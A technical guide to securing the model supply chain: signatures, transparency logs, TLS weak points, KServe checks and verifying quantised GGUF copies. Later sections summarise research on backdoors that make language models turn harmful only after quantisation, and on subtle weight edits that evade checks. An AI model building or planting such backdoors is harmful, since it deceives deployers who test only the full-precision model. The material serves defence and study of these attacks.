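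OpenAI could wait because Apple also has to approve macOS applications, and the two companies had blocked new approvals under the old certificate. The model-signing program does not check with any equivalent outside party, so a deployer that learns a model-signing key has been stolen should stop accepting that key immediately.

### How short-lived certificates change the problem

Sigstore's login-based certificates expire soon after signing, so an attacker would target the publisher's account rather than a signing key. Verifiers accept a signature if the signer made it while the certificate was valid, and the transparency log provides evidence of when that was.

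Sigstore's *Threat Model* states that the service does not handle account theft. Stronger login checks offer only limited protection. According to the blog Adventures in Nodeland, the attacker in the Axios case had taken over the maintainer's logged-in session. If Axios had used login-based publishing, the malicious release would have had the real maintainer's valid signature. *DiVerify* (2024) proposes a threshold here too, requiring the signer to pass several identity checks before receiving a certificate.

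Recovering from a stolen account is easier than recovering from a stolen long-lived key. Sigstore's *Don't Panic* recommends removing the account from the list of accepted signers, replacing anything suspect that is already running, and then searching the log for everything the account signed. Each log entry has a time and a digest, so once the account's owner identifies the genuine signatures, deployers can narrow down when the theft happened and block the digests of the other files. After the owner recovers the account, deployers can accept it again without distributing a new key.

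The log also lets a deployer keep accepting signatures made before the key was stolen. But the verification commands in the model-signing documentation include no cut-off date, so staff would have to check for themselves that each logged time is earlier than the theft.

Publishers can use Sigstore's rekor-monitor to notice a key theft early. The program alerts them when a signature under their name appears in the log. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) reports on work to make it ready for production use. Sigstore's documentation describes identity monitoring for only one type of log entry, the default for its general signing tool, so a model publisher should sign a test model and check that the monitor raises an alert.

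### What hubs and the signing format offer today

A deployer cannot yet tell from the model-signing format which release is current. When OpenSSF introduced the format in 2025, it planned to add the model's version later, among other details. A signed version number would help expose a mislabelled old release, but a deployer would still need a recent statement that no higher number exists. Kliukovkin's proposed serving-time check for KServe would cover the model's name and, where available, its version, but would not establish whether the release is current.

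Sigstore uses TUF to distribute the keys of its own services, so a client can tell if somebody is serving outdated Sigstore keys. This protection does not extend to the models that people sign with Sigstore.

On NGC, no step in NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* checks whether a newer release exists or whether NVIDIA has revoked the certificate. The example version, "bf16-tool-calling-fix", describes a repair but does not indicate whether another version came before or after it.

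A deployer that asks Hugging Face for the latest commit on "main" relies on the hub to identify that commit correctly. An intruder in the hub's systems could return an old commit instead, and the files would still match that old commit's identifier.

A hub could adopt TUF by holding the root keys and letting each publisher sign only for its own models. Samuel and colleagues built such a prototype for PyPI, which then had just over 8,000 libraries. The prototype's snapshot file was about 1.5 MB, or 460 KB compressed, and changed with every new release. At the same size per entry, a snapshot for the roughly 3.3 million model repositories on Hugging Face would take about 600 MB. The current specification lets a hub shrink the file by leaving out digests, but a hub that large would need a more compact design than the prototype.

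### What a deployer can add alone

The simplest addition is to set a minimum version for each model. Since publishers' labels may have no clear order, the deployer can number the releases itself and record the manifest digest beside each number. Suppose release 5 has a known security fault, release 6 fixes it, and release 7 is in use. With the minimum set at 6, staff can go back to release 6 if release 7 works badly, but nobody can bring back release 5. The people who run the mirror should not be able to change this list.

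The deployer also needs release notices from a source that an intruder at the hub does not control, such as the publisher's mailing list or website. The most useful notices give the model's name, version, date and manifest digest, so the deployer can detect substitution as well as rollback. If a notice lists a release that is missing from the hub, the deployer should ask the publisher why. The same source can carry warnings about stolen keys, including warnings that an attacker would keep off the hub.

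Silence is harder to interpret, because there may be no update or somebody may have blocked the notice. A deployer with a supply contract can ask the vendor for a signed monthly message that names the current version, even when nothing has changed. This message works like a timestamp file that is renewed once a month. If the deployer investigates whenever it is late, an attacker can hide an update for little more than a month.

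A large deployer can also run TUF inside its own network and sign the releases it has approved. A mirror or cache could then serve a withdrawn model as the current one only until the deployer's own timestamp expires. The internal system cannot detect when the hub hides a new release, so the deployer still needs the outside notices.

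## Protect the transfer and check the files where they arrive

After choosing a release, a deployer must get the files onto its machines unchanged, and most downloads rely on TLS for this. TLS confirms that the download program has reached the server it asked for and that nobody changed the data on the way. It does not confirm that the file stored on the server is genuine, and it does not protect the data beyond the end of the connection.

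The download connection often ends somewhere other than the hub. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, list mirrors, registries, proxies and caches as places where an attacker could change the code that comes with a model. A deployer that allows remote code would then run the attacker's version, even if the publisher's repository is clean.

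### Where TLS protection ends

Many companies inspect their staff's web traffic with a proxy, which answers in the hub's place using a certificate it has made for huggingface.co. The download program accepts this certificate because the company has installed its own certificate authority on the machine. The proxy decrypts the traffic, examines it and opens a second TLS connection to the hub. Anyone who breaks into the proxy can read access tokens and replace model files, while the download program reports a normal secure connection. Staff can find out whether a proxy is decrypting their downloads by checking whether the company's own authority issued the certificate.

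Hugging Face's download program takes its server address from an environment variable, HF_ENDPOINT. Organisations use it to direct downloads to an internal or public mirror. The server's certificate then only has to match the mirror's name, and the mirror's operator can supply any files and may also receive the user's access token. Somebody who can edit a start-up script can use the same variable to redirect every later download without changing the model's name or the pinned commit.

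Siddiq and colleagues point out that an attacker who replaces files in a local cache can get them loaded repeatedly with no further network access. Hugging Face's program names each large cached file after its digest but does not recompute the digest when it loads the file.

Sometimes staff switch off the certificate check because it gets in their way. KServe's documentation for an older version, 0.13, gives two ways to handle model registries with self-signed certificates, which no outside authority has issued. Users can give the download program the right certificate to trust, or they can skip the check. Skipping it leaves the data encrypted, but the program will accept any server that answers, including an attacker's.

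Engineers are more tempted to turn off certificate checks when the checks are unreliable. Intel's *Release Notes* for its model download tool listed intermittent certificate errors as a known issue in 2026, with the cause still under investigation. The errors came from curl, a common download program, whose `--insecure` option suppresses them by skipping the check. An engineer who adds that option to get past a temporary error may leave it in the script for years.

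Plain HTTP has no certificate or encryption, so anyone on the route can change the files. KServe accepts model addresses that begin with "http" as well as "https".

| Weak point | What TLS still establishes | Setting that closes it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection proxy | The program reached the company's proxy | Exempt the hub's domains from inspection. If the company refuses, add its authority to the program's trusted certificates and leave the check on |
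| Mirror | The program reached the mirror | Set HF_ENDPOINT centrally to a mirror the deployer runs, and block other download addresses at the firewall |
| Cache | Nothing about files already on the disk | Give the account that runs the model read-only access to the cache |
| Disabled certificate check | Nothing about who sent the file | In KServe, supply the registry's certificate through `caBundleConfigMapName`. Search scripts for `--insecure`, `verify=False` and Git's `http.sslVerify=false` |
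| Plain HTTP | Nothing, because there is no TLS | Reject model addresses that begin with "http://". With curl, `--proto =https` also refuses redirects to plain HTTP |

These settings remove unnecessary openings, but they do not help if an intruder controls the hub, the approved mirror or a proxy the company has chosen to keep. In those cases, the deployer has to check the files.

### Why the digest has to come by another route

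Suppose an intruder in a company's proxy replaces a model's weights. The genuine file has the digest 5b20 and the replacement has e913 (both shortened here to four characters). An employee compares the downloaded file's digest with the one on the model's page. The digests match because the page comes through the same proxy, where the intruder has changed 5b20 to e913. Downloading the file again or running Hugging Face's verification command would not help, because those requests also pass through the proxy.

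A digest that arrives by another route would expose the change. An employee could read it on a phone over a mobile network, or get it from a contact at the publisher. A different website is not enough if the traffic takes the same path. For example, IBM names the signer of its Granite models on its own site, which an intruder at Hugging Face could not alter, but an intruder in the employee's proxy could alter what the employee receives from either site.

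A signature can safely travel with the model, even through a hostile proxy. The deployer needs to get the publisher's key or identity by a separate route only when it first sets up the check or when the publisher changes that key or identity, whereas an independent digest has to arrive separately for every release.

Nesbitt describes how Linux distributions sign packages with an archive key and users' machines accept only packages with that signature, so it matters little who runs the server that delivers them. A hub's signature could protect models on mirrors and proxies in the same way.

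The verification program needs protection too. IBM's instructions are to install it over the network with pip, Python's package installer. An intruder who can replace models in transit might also replace this program with one that accepts everything. Staff should check the program's digest against one obtained by an independent route, then keep an approved copy and use it from then on.

### Where to place the check

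Google recommends verifying a model's signature when somebody uploads it to a hub, when a deployer selects it for an application, and when a developer trains it further. A hub that has verified the signature can show the result on the model's page. Users can then rely on that result or repeat the check themselves, as Sigstore suggests.

It is reasonable to rely on the hub's check when choosing a model, but not to protect a transfer. The hub checks the file before sending it, so its check cannot detect later changes on a proxy, mirror or cache. A check in the deployer's internal store catches changes made up to that point. The file needs another check after it is copied from the store to the serving machine.

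Staff should also confirm that the check rejects altered or unsigned models. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) demonstrates this with one of IBM's Granite models. The program verifies the signed model, then reports "Signature mismatch" after the user deletes the model's configuration file. A deployer can run similar tests on its own system by separately deleting a file, changing one byte, and removing the signature. The model server should refuse to start each time.

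### Why KServe's earlier checks cannot vouch for a model

KServe runs on Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across a cluster of machines. Before a program starts, Kubernetes can apply admission checks to its configuration, for example to refuse software without an approved signature. In a July 2026 study, Kliukovkin examined whether such checks can also protect models.

Its threat model treats the remote storage and the network as hostile. It trusts the model's configuration and the cluster's policies, since an attacker who could rewrite those could defeat any check on the files. It also trusts the cluster's control software, the serving machine, and every program in the model server's pod, the group of containers that Kubernetes starts together.

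An admission check works from the configuration and finishes before the download begins, so it cannot verify the files that arrive. Suppose the configuration requests the branch "main". At 10:00 the admission check looks up the branch, finds commit A and approves it. An intruder then moves the branch to commit B, and at 10:01 the start-up program requests "main" and downloads B. Pinning commit A in the configuration would prevent this, but hostile storage could still return other files when asked for A. A program that handles the arriving bytes therefore has to compare them with an expected digest.

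The answer is different if the deployer packages the model as a container image, the format Kubernetes uses for software. An admission check can then approve an image by its digest, and the cluster's own image software fetches the approved content. Kliukovkin compared four ways to deliver a model and timed three of them with a 140 GB test model, measuring from the creation of the server to its first answer.

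| Delivery method | Can an admission check vouch for the files? | First start on a machine | Later start on the same machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image in a companion container | Yes, if the configuration gives a digest | 77 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Image that Kubernetes attaches as a read-only volume | Yes, if the configuration gives a digest | 76 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Image that KServe's start-up program downloads | No | Not measured | Not measured |
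| Separate files from a storage bucket | No | 39 minutes | 41 minutes |

Images are slower to load the first time because the machine writes the data to disk and then unpacks it. After that, the machine keeps a copy and can start another server within seconds. With separate files, KServe downloads everything again at each start. A deployer that often adds servers to handle extra traffic therefore has a practical reason to use images as well as a security reason. The deployer still has to verify the publisher's signature before packaging the model. Current admission tools also need custom configuration to find the reference to an attached image.

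### Why a missing signature must block startup

Most KServe models are still separate files. Kliukovkin proposed that KServe's start-up program verify these models after downloading them and before the model server can use them. KServe already decrypts confidential models at this point, so the project has accepted that the program can do security work. The deployer would supply an expected digest, a signature policy or both. Because a model consists of many files, the digest would cover the manifest.

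In the proposal's "enforce" mode, the server starts only if verification succeeds. Verification fails if the signature is missing, the verifier crashes, or the source of trusted keys can't be reached. Checking a signature only when one is present would be easy to defeat, because the signature normally sits beside the model, and an attacker who can replace the weights can delete the signature too.

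This strictness lets an attacker who controls the storage prevent new servers from starting by deleting every signature. Kliukovkin accepts this risk, which is usually the better choice because staff notice a server that fails to start but may not notice one that runs an altered model. A deployer can reduce the disruption by keeping a second verified copy of the model in storage with different passwords.

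The proposal also has a "warn" mode, which reports a failure but starts the server anyway. This gives organisations time to find unsigned models before they turn on enforcement, but Kliukovkin wants the mode to have an end date because it provides no protection. Only administrators of the whole cluster could change a team's setting, so that a team in a hurry couldn't turn off its own protection.

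KServe's community was still reviewing the proposal in July 2026, so version 0.18, introduced in April, does not include it (Spolti, 2026, *Announcing KServe v0.18*). Deployers on a later version should check the release notes for the feature before relying on it. However, KServe has adopted Kliukovkin's method for attaching images as volumes.

A deployer that wants to keep separate files can use Sigstore's model validation operator, which verifies signed models on a storage volume attached to the cluster when selected pods start. Staff can verify a release in the internal store, copy it with its signature to such a volume, and have KServe load it from there. Kliukovkin notes that the operator acts only on pods with the right label, so an admission rule should refuse any model server without that label. The operator also cannot check a plain digest, so it is less useful for unsigned models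 unless the deployer signs them itself.

### What hashing costs

Computing the digest of a large model requires reading every byte, which deployers may worry will delay new servers. Kliukovkin measured the delay on a cloud machine with 32 GB of memory. One test computed the SHA-256 digest as the data arrived, and another computed it after the download finished by reading the files back from disk.

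| Model size | Download only | Hashing during download | Hashing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 GB | 190.3 seconds | 190.4 seconds | 203.6 seconds (7% longer) |
| 140 GB | 2,220.4 seconds | 2,219.8 seconds | 3,406.8 seconds (53% longer) |

Hashing during the download added less than 0.1% to the download time for both the 14 GB and 140 GB models, because one processor core could hash the data faster than the network and disk could deliver it. Hashing the 140 GB model in a separate pass took almost 20 minutes, because the model was too large to stay in memory and the machine had to read it all from disk again. The 14 GB model fitted in memory, so the delay was much shorter.

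The 53% figure depends on the equipment. The extra pass read about 118 MB per second, close to the test disk's limit of 131 MB per second, so a faster disk would shorten that pass. With a very fast network and disk, hashing during the download might also add noticeable time. With a 2 GB model, which the machine could handle almost entirely in memory, the download took 1.4 seconds without hashing and 2.3 seconds with it. Kliukovkin draws no conclusion from that test because the times varied too much.

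These figures cover only the digests. Kliukovkin did not measure the time to check a signature. That time does not grow with the size of the model, but the check may involve requests to outside services.

The standard model-signing program reads files that are already on disk, so running it at every start would add a separate pass over them. A deployer can instead run it once in the internal store and save the verified manifest. The serving machines can then hash each file as they copy it and compare the results with that manifest. The model server must not have access to the files until the comparison is complete.

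Hashing a file during the copy checks the bytes that arrived, but not what the disk stored. If a disk error or an intruder later changes the file, only a separate pass over the stored copy might detect the change.

### Changes after the check

After any check, the files can still change before the software loads them. In KServe, the verified files sit on a volume that other containers in the same pod may be able to write to. A malicious container could alter them, and so could an employee with permission to run commands inside the pod. Kliukovkin's design makes the volume read-only for the model server but relies on cluster policy to control everything else.

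Restarts can extend the period between checking the files and loading them from seconds to weeks. If only the model server crashes, Kubernetes restarts it without repeating the start-up steps, so the server loads the files again without a new check. A system that reuses earlier check results should record them by digest, never by the model's name, because a new file under the old name could otherwise inherit the old file's approval.

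The Linux feature fs-verity guards against changes to a file on disk. It stores digests of the file's blocks, makes the contents read-only, and checks each block when a program reads it from disk. An administrator could still replace the whole file, so the loading program should compare the file's overall fs-verity digest with an approved value when it opens the file. Alternatively, the program can read the model into memory once, check it there, and load it from the same memory.

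The model may still have to travel from the processor's memory to a GPU, the chip that does most of its calculations. An attacker who can reach the GPU's memory or the connection to it could change the weights after the processor has finished its check. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) describes this attack and proposes computing the digests on the GPU itself.

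Moving the digest calculation is not enough if the software reads the file twice. In Spoczynski and Melara's Python example, the loader reads the model file to compute its digest, then opens the file again to load it into the processor's memory. An attacker could replace the file between the two reads. The full design's strongest protection is also not yet available, because it depends on future hardware that would let a GPU prove it ran the check correctly.

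Gan and Ghodsi's Sentry checks the copy of the weights in GPU memory. Each step of ordinary SHA-256 depends on the one before, so it cannot spread the work across a GPU's thousands of small processors. Sentry therefore uses a Merkle tree. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes and computes all their digests in parallel. It then joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating until one digest remains. In Sentry's tests, the older OpenAI model GPT2-XL takes up 8.6 GB, which makes about a million blocks and 20 rounds of pairing.

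With the hash function SHA3, Sentry computed this digest for GPT2-XL up to 269 times faster than Sigstore's method running on an ordinary processor. With SHA-256, which model signatures usually use, Sentry was between 1.1 and 30 times faster on the main test GPU, depending on the model and the version of Sentry. The gain is smaller because modern processors have special instructions for SHA-256. On another GPU, NVIDIA's A100, Sentry was up to about 52 times faster with SHA-256.

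Hashing speed matters most when a server loads a model from a local disk, perhaps many times a day. Kliukovkin's results suggest that an ordinary processor can usually hash a file as fast as it downloads. Hashing GPT2-XL on the processor took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function, which is a noticeable delay if the file is already on the machine.

Sentry supports only NVIDIA GPUs. The largest model Gan and Ghodsi tested was GPT2-XL, with 1.6 billion parameters, and they did not test a model that has to be split across several GPUs, as many current models must be. Sentry also calculates its digest from the weights in memory and by a different method from the file's SHA-256 digest, so a deployer cannot compare it with the digests in an ordinary model signature. The publisher would have to sign a Sentry digest, or the deployer could make one after verifying the original files.

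Sentry's GPU check covers the weights but not the tokenizer, chat template or custom code, which other parts of the software use, so a deployer would still have to verify those files separately. If the serving software converted the weights to a lower precision as it loaded them, their digest would change, and Sentry would reject a model that nobody had tampered with.

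## Check a converted or quantised copy against the signed original

Many deployers run a quantised copy made by a third party, and the publisher's signature on the full-precision weights does not cover that copy. According to llama.cpp's *quantize*, the documentation for a widely used conversion program, quantising the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to a common 4-bit format shrinks it from 32.1 GB to 4.9 GB. In its tests, the 4-bit copy also generated text more than twice as fast as a 16-bit one.

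Quantised copies account for about 4% of Hugging Face downloads, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), but they are the usual choice for people who run language models on their own machines with llama.cpp or Ollama.

Copies of a model from two converters rarely match even when neither has been tampered with, so comparing them is a poor way to detect tampering. *EvoCache* (Wang and Buyya, 2026) examined the 1,000 most-downloaded GGUF repositories and grouped files from different publishers that had the same model and quantisation setting. In 724 of the 738 groups, the publishers shared no identical files.

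A match between converted copies can also mislead. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026) found the same converted weights for Microsoft's Phi-3.5 in the official Ollama library and in three Hugging Face uploads. A deployer that compared the four files might think that four separate conversions agreed, when the weights all came from one.

### Why honest conversions differ

The common GGUF formats divide the weights into small blocks. The conversion program stores a scale for each block and a small whole number, called a code, for each weight. Multiplying the code by the scale gives an approximation of the original weight. Some formats also add an offset, which the following example leaves out.

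| Original weight | Code | Value with scale 0.100 | Value with scale 0.102 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 3 | 0.300 | 0.306 |
| −0.52 | −5 | −0.500 | −0.510 |
| 0.71 | 7 | 0.700 | 0.714 |
| Sum of squared errors | | 0.00050 | 0.00015 |

The program tries several scales and keeps the one with the smallest error, so it would choose 0.102. A converter can also supply a calibration file, made by running the model on sample text, that ranks the weights by importance. If the file made errors in the first weight count 100 times as much, the total error would be 0.0005 for a scale of 0.100 and 0.0037 for 0.102, and the program would choose 0.100 instead, though both are legitimate conversions of the same weights.

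The result can also depend on the processor. Some can multiply and add in one step and round once, while others round after each operation. When two scales are almost tied, that difference in rounding can decide which one the program picks. A compiler setting called floating-point contraction controls whether the program combines the two operations.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai converted one model with the same release of llama.cpp on an Apple computer with an ARM processor and a Linux computer with an x86 processor. Each computer produced the same files every time, but the files differed between computers in three of the four formats tested. They matched in the fourth, Q8_0, which does not search for a scale. With contraction switched off, all four formats matched, and a standard measure of text prediction changed by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance.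 A proposal to switch contraction off by default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

### How many popular copies an outsider could rebuild

Liu and Tsai define the Independent Verifiability Rate as the share of converted files in a sample that an outsider can rebuild bit for bit. They took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, dropped two that had no model weights, and examined one file from each of the other 198.

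To count as verifiable, a repository had to disclose or link to everything needed to rebuild the copy: the full-precision weights, the version of the conversion program, any calibration file, and the build environment. The environment includes the compiler, processor type and contraction setting.

| What the repository disclosed | Repositories out of 198 |
|---|---|
| Everything needed for a rebuild | 0 |
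| Obtainable source weights and any calibration file | 148 |
| The same, if the repository itself must offer a full-precision GGUF file | 111 |
| The llama.cpp release, on the model card | 19 |
| The full build environment | 0 |

GGUF has no field for the build environment, so a repository could pass only if its model card gave those details, and none did. The figure of 148 is an upper limit because, for fine-tuned models, Liu and Tsai accepted the parent model's public weights, which are not the weights the converter used.

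The zero measures only disclosure. A rebuilder may still be able to reproduce the files by guessing the missing settings. If a guess produces a file with the same digest, the rebuild has succeeded. If no guess works, the converter may have altered the model or the rebuilder may have missed a setting.

### Rebuilding eight files

To find out what was missing, Liu and Tsai tried to rebuild eight files from four Qwen models. They chose conversions by bartowski, a Hugging Face account that discloses more than most. It publishes its full-precision files and calibration files, and names the llama.cpp release it used. From this information alone, they could rebuild one of the eight files.

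They then supplied the contraction setting and the recipe, both of which the model cards omit. The recipe lists the precision of each tensor (a table of weights). A format name such as Q4_K_M does not fully determine the recipe, because a converter can keep some tensors at higher precision. For the smallest model's Q4_K_M file, adding the recipe raised the number of matching tensors on x86 from 260 to all 335. Rebuilders can read the recipe from the published file.

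With both settings, seven of the eight files matched exactly on x86 and five on ARM. The two extra failures on ARM were harmless, because the computers had stored different codes for blocks containing only zeros. The file that failed on both x86 and ARM came from an older llama.cpp release, whose conversion code depends on the machine that compiles it. Liu and Tsai tried six builds, and the best matched 170 of the file's 339 tensors.

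Recomputing the calibration file didn't work either. Even with the text that bartowski's card linked to and the stated release, none of the 186 entries came out identical. The typical difference was about 0.006%, but using the new file changed 141 of the 335 tensors in the converted model. Anyone rebuilding the model therefore needs the converter's exact calibration file.

These results come from one unusually open publisher, so they cannot show how many of the 148 files with obtainable sources are reproducible. The eight rebuilds started from bartowski's full-precision GGUF files instead of Qwen's original weights, so they could not detect changes introduced in the conversion from those weights to GGUF. Liu and Tsai reproduced that conversion exactly for one other Qwen model.

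They also compared only the tensors, so a match would not have revealed the altered chat templates or the hidden program in the Mir2k models.

### What the converter's signature leaves open

If a converter changes some of Meta's signed Llama weights during conversion and signs the result, Meta's signature on the original and the converter's signature on the copy are both valid. A deployer that checks both signatures still has no evidence that the copy is a faithful conversion of the original.

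An exact match between the copy and a rebuild is much stronger evidence than a close match, which would leave room for tampering. Liu and Tsai estimate that in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, an attacker could make about two million small, randomly placed changes without exceeding the differences between honest builds. A targeted attack needs far fewer changes. They slightly altered the numbers for a single token, which made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and none of their statistical checks detected the change.

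### A manifest for rebuilding

Liu and Tsai propose that the converter sign a manifest of everything that went into the conversion.

| Input | What the manifest records | Why a rebuilder needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Source weights | Digest of the full-precision file | To start from the same weights |
| Recipe | Precision of every tensor | The format name leaves some choices open |
| Calibration | Digest of the exact file | A recomputed file can change the result |
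| Build environment | llama.cpp release, compiler, processor type and contraction setting | Each can affect the chosen scales |
| Other components | Tokenizer, chat template and metadata | They are part of the finished GGUF file |

A full check would then have these steps:

1. Verify the publisher's signature on the original weights and the converter's signature on the manifest.
2. Convert the original weights to a full-precision GGUF file and compare it with the digest in the manifest.
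3. Obtain the calibration file and check its digest.
4. Compile the stated llama.cpp release with the recorded settings.
5. Quantise the model with the recorded recipe and compare the result with the published file. The program may write local file paths into the metadata, so the rebuilder may have to set those entries aside before comparing.
6. Compare the tokenizer and chat template with the publisher's own. A rebuild copies whatever the manifest specifies, including a malicious template.

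A deployer that completes these steps has made its own copy and could run that instead. The proposal saves work only if a few organisations rebuild models for everyone else. They would publish signed results in a transparency log, so that a converter could not remove a report of a mismatch unnoticed. Deployers would look up the result for the file they want.

A tool called ggufpacker already packages the inputs for its own conversions and rebuilds them on different machines. None of the signing and record-keeping standards that Liu and Tsai examined requires converters to disclose all this information.

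### The limits of checking a sample

A rebuilder could save effort by converting and comparing only a random sample of the model. The arithmetic is the same as for behavioural tests. If 0.1% of the units are altered, 3,000 random checks have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of finding at least one altered unit.

In the following table, a unit is a group of 256 weights. A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million of them.

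| Altered units | Share of the model | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 27,000 | 0.1% | About 3,000 |
| 2,700 | 0.01% | About 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.0004% | About 800,000 |
| 1 | 0.000004% | About 26 million |

Sampling is good at detecting widespread changes, but an attacker may need to alter only a few units, as the "opposite of hot" example shows. It also saves less than it appears to, because the rebuilder has to confirm that the original weights for each sampled unit are genuine. With an ordinary digest, this means downloading the whole full-precision file, about 14 GB for this model. Once that file is on the machine, converting all of it is simpler and catches every change.

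### Originals that turn harmful when quantised

Every rebuild check relies on the original weights being trustworthy. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) built models that behave well at full precision and badly after an honest third party quantises them. They first trained a harmful model and estimated how far each weight could move without changing its quantised code. With a scale of 0.102, for example, any weight between 0.255 and 0.357 gets the code 3. They then retrained the model to behave well while keeping the weights within those limits. Quantising the new weights largely restored the harmful model.

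In a test on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a security scanner found no flaws in 99.9% of the code generated by the altered model at full precision, compared with 71.5% for the unaltered model. After conversion to Q4_K_M, the altered model's figure fell to 20%. A deployer that tested only the full-precision version would have had reason to prefer the attacker's model.

A rebuild would produce the same harmful file, and the original publisher's signature would still be valid. The attacker has to be the publisher or someone who can change the weights before the publisher signs them, so an unknown developer's fine-tuned model carries more risk than an established company's release. The attack may also be hard to carry out. Liu and Tsai ran the published code on a smaller model and did not get a working attack.

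The problem also affects formats other than GGUF. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) used other 8-bit and 4-bit formats to attack translation models. When translating invented military messages, their models never confused friendly and hostile forces at 16-bit precision, but did so in up to 85% of cases after quantisation.

The best available check is to give the same requests to the original and to the exact file that will run, and investigate any difference in behaviour. *AGENTQ* (2026) recommends this comparison but says it works best alongside a search for trigger phrases, because some copies misbehave only when a trigger is present. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an adapter that makes a model misbehave only when the base model is quantised, so testers should also try any adapter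 with both the original and the quantised base model.

Adding a little random noise to the weights before quantising them can also disrupt the attack. Egashira and colleagues found that the right amount differs between models and that too much makes the model worse. The noise also changes the converted file, so anyone rebuilding the file to check it would have to add exactly the same noise.

### Faithful copies that do not work

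Patodiya tested 305 files from the official Ollama library and found seven that could solve at most six of 164 programming tasks. He or she rebuilt five of them from the original weights, and every tensor matched the library's copy. The files had been converted accurately, but the quantisation method had ruined the models. For one 3-billion-parameter coding model, adding a calibration file raised the 2-bit copy's score from 0 to more than 100 of the 164 tasks.

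An earlier version of Patodiya's study called these files defective conversions because it compared them with calibrated copies from another converter. A rebuild with the same recipe corrected the mistake.

A missing chat template can also make good weights look broken. Two other coding files scored 16 and 18 out of 164 without the right template, and 98 and 101 with it.

A short test of 15 programming tasks flagged all seven broken files and typically took about 30 seconds per file. Deployers that use models for work other than programming need their own tests. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that small models below 4-bit precision can keep writing fluently after they have lost the meanings of rare words, so skimming a few answers may not reveal the damage.

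### Choosing where the copy comes from

| Choice | Whom the deployer has to trust | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Convert the signed weights in-house | The publisher and the makers of the conversion software | Needs storage, memory and staff time |
| Use the publisher's official conversion | The publisher, including its conversion process | May not exist for the wanted model or format |
| Demand a rebuildable conversion | The publisher and at least one honest rebuilder | Few converters disclose enough |
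| Accept an unverified conversion | The publisher and the converter | Tampering may go unnoticed |

Converting in-house is the best choice for a deployer that can store and process the original. After verifying the signed weights, staff need two commands:

```
python3 convert_hf_to_gguf.py ./mymodel/
./llama-quantize ./mymodel/ggml-model-f16.gguf \
    ./mymodel/ggml-model-Q4_K_M.gguf Q4_K_M
```

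The machine needs enough memory to hold the model. llama.cpp lists 280.9 GB for the 32-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, and a 16-bit version needs about half that. For a format with few bits per weight, staff should also make a calibration file, preferably from text that resembles the deployer's own work, as Qwen advises in its conversion guide. They should pin the llama.cpp release, keep the calibration file and sign the finished model with the deployer's own key. Later updates can then go through the same process.

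An official conversion is nearly as good and takes less work. IBM's *gguf* describes an automated process that converts selected Granite models, checks that each one runs in llama.cpp, and publishes the results. It also lists the llama.cpp release used for most of them. The deployer should check that the publisher has signed the GGUF files, not just the original model.

Requiring a rebuildable conversion makes the most sense when the deployer pays the converter and can put the manifest in the contract. If the converter cannot disclose its inputs, attested hardware could instead provide evidence of which program ran on which files.

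Accepting an unverified copy can be reasonable for an experiment on a machine with no sensitive data. The deployer should still pin the file, scan it and compare its chat template with the publisher's. For a model that handles customer data or can run commands, the effort of converting the signed weights is usually small compared with the damage an altered copy could do.

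## Keep evidence of what was sent, received and installed

The checks described so far help a deployer decide whether to use an update. If the update causes harm months later, the deployer may also have to convince a vendor, a customer or a court of what happened. By then someone may have a reason to deny having sent, received or approved it.

### Four facts that somebody may deny

Suppose a vendor releases version 7 of a model. A dispute can be about whether the vendor released it, whether it reached the deployer, whether the deployer accepted it, or whether a particular machine ran it.

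| Fact in dispute | Who may deny it | Evidence that usually settles it |
|---|---|---|
| The publisher released this version | The publisher | Its signature on the manifest, with proof that the signature existed before anyone could have stolen the key |
| The version reached the deployer | The deployer | The deployer's signature on an acknowledgement that contains the manifest digest |
| The deployer accepted it | The deployer, or the employee who approved it | The approver's signature, made with a personal key, on the manifest digest and the check results |
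| A given machine ran it | The deployer, or the company that hosts the machine | A digest computed as the machine loaded the files, signed with a key that its administrators cannot copy |

Some processors can produce evidence for the last row. They measure the software that starts on them and sign the result with a key locked inside the hardware, which shows what the machine loaded. To show which version gave a particular answer, the serving software also has to save the manifest digest with each answer.

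An ordinary server log is weak evidence for any of the four facts, because its owner can edit it. The vendor's log might record that the vendor sent 131 GB to the deployer's address at 10:02 on 3 March, but an administrator could have added that entry a year later. Even a genuine entry shows only that data left the vendor's server, and the data may have gone only as far as a proxy or cache.

Logs are more convincing when they count against the party that produces them, or when an independent company keeps them. A deployer can also send a digest of each day's log to an outside party. The deployer then cannot change that day's entries unnoticed, though it could have written false entries before sending the digest.

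### Why receipt is harder to prove than origin

*An Intensive Survey of Fair Non-repudiation Protocols* (Kremer, Markowitch and Zhou, 2002) distinguishes two kinds of evidence. The recipient keeps evidence of origin in case the sender denies sending something, and the sender keeps evidence of receipt in case the recipient denies getting it.

A publisher can provide evidence of origin by sending a signature with the update, although few do. Evidence of receipt has to come from the deployer. If the vendor sends a security fix first, the deployer can install it without signing for it and later claim that it never arrived. If the deployer signs first, the vendor can withhold the fix and keep the acknowledgement, which may entitle it to payment.

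This is the problem of fair exchange. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner explain in *Fair Exchange* that the two sides cannot swap digital items at the same moment, because sending takes time and either side can break the connection. The sender also cannot reliably take an item back, since the recipient may have kept a copy.

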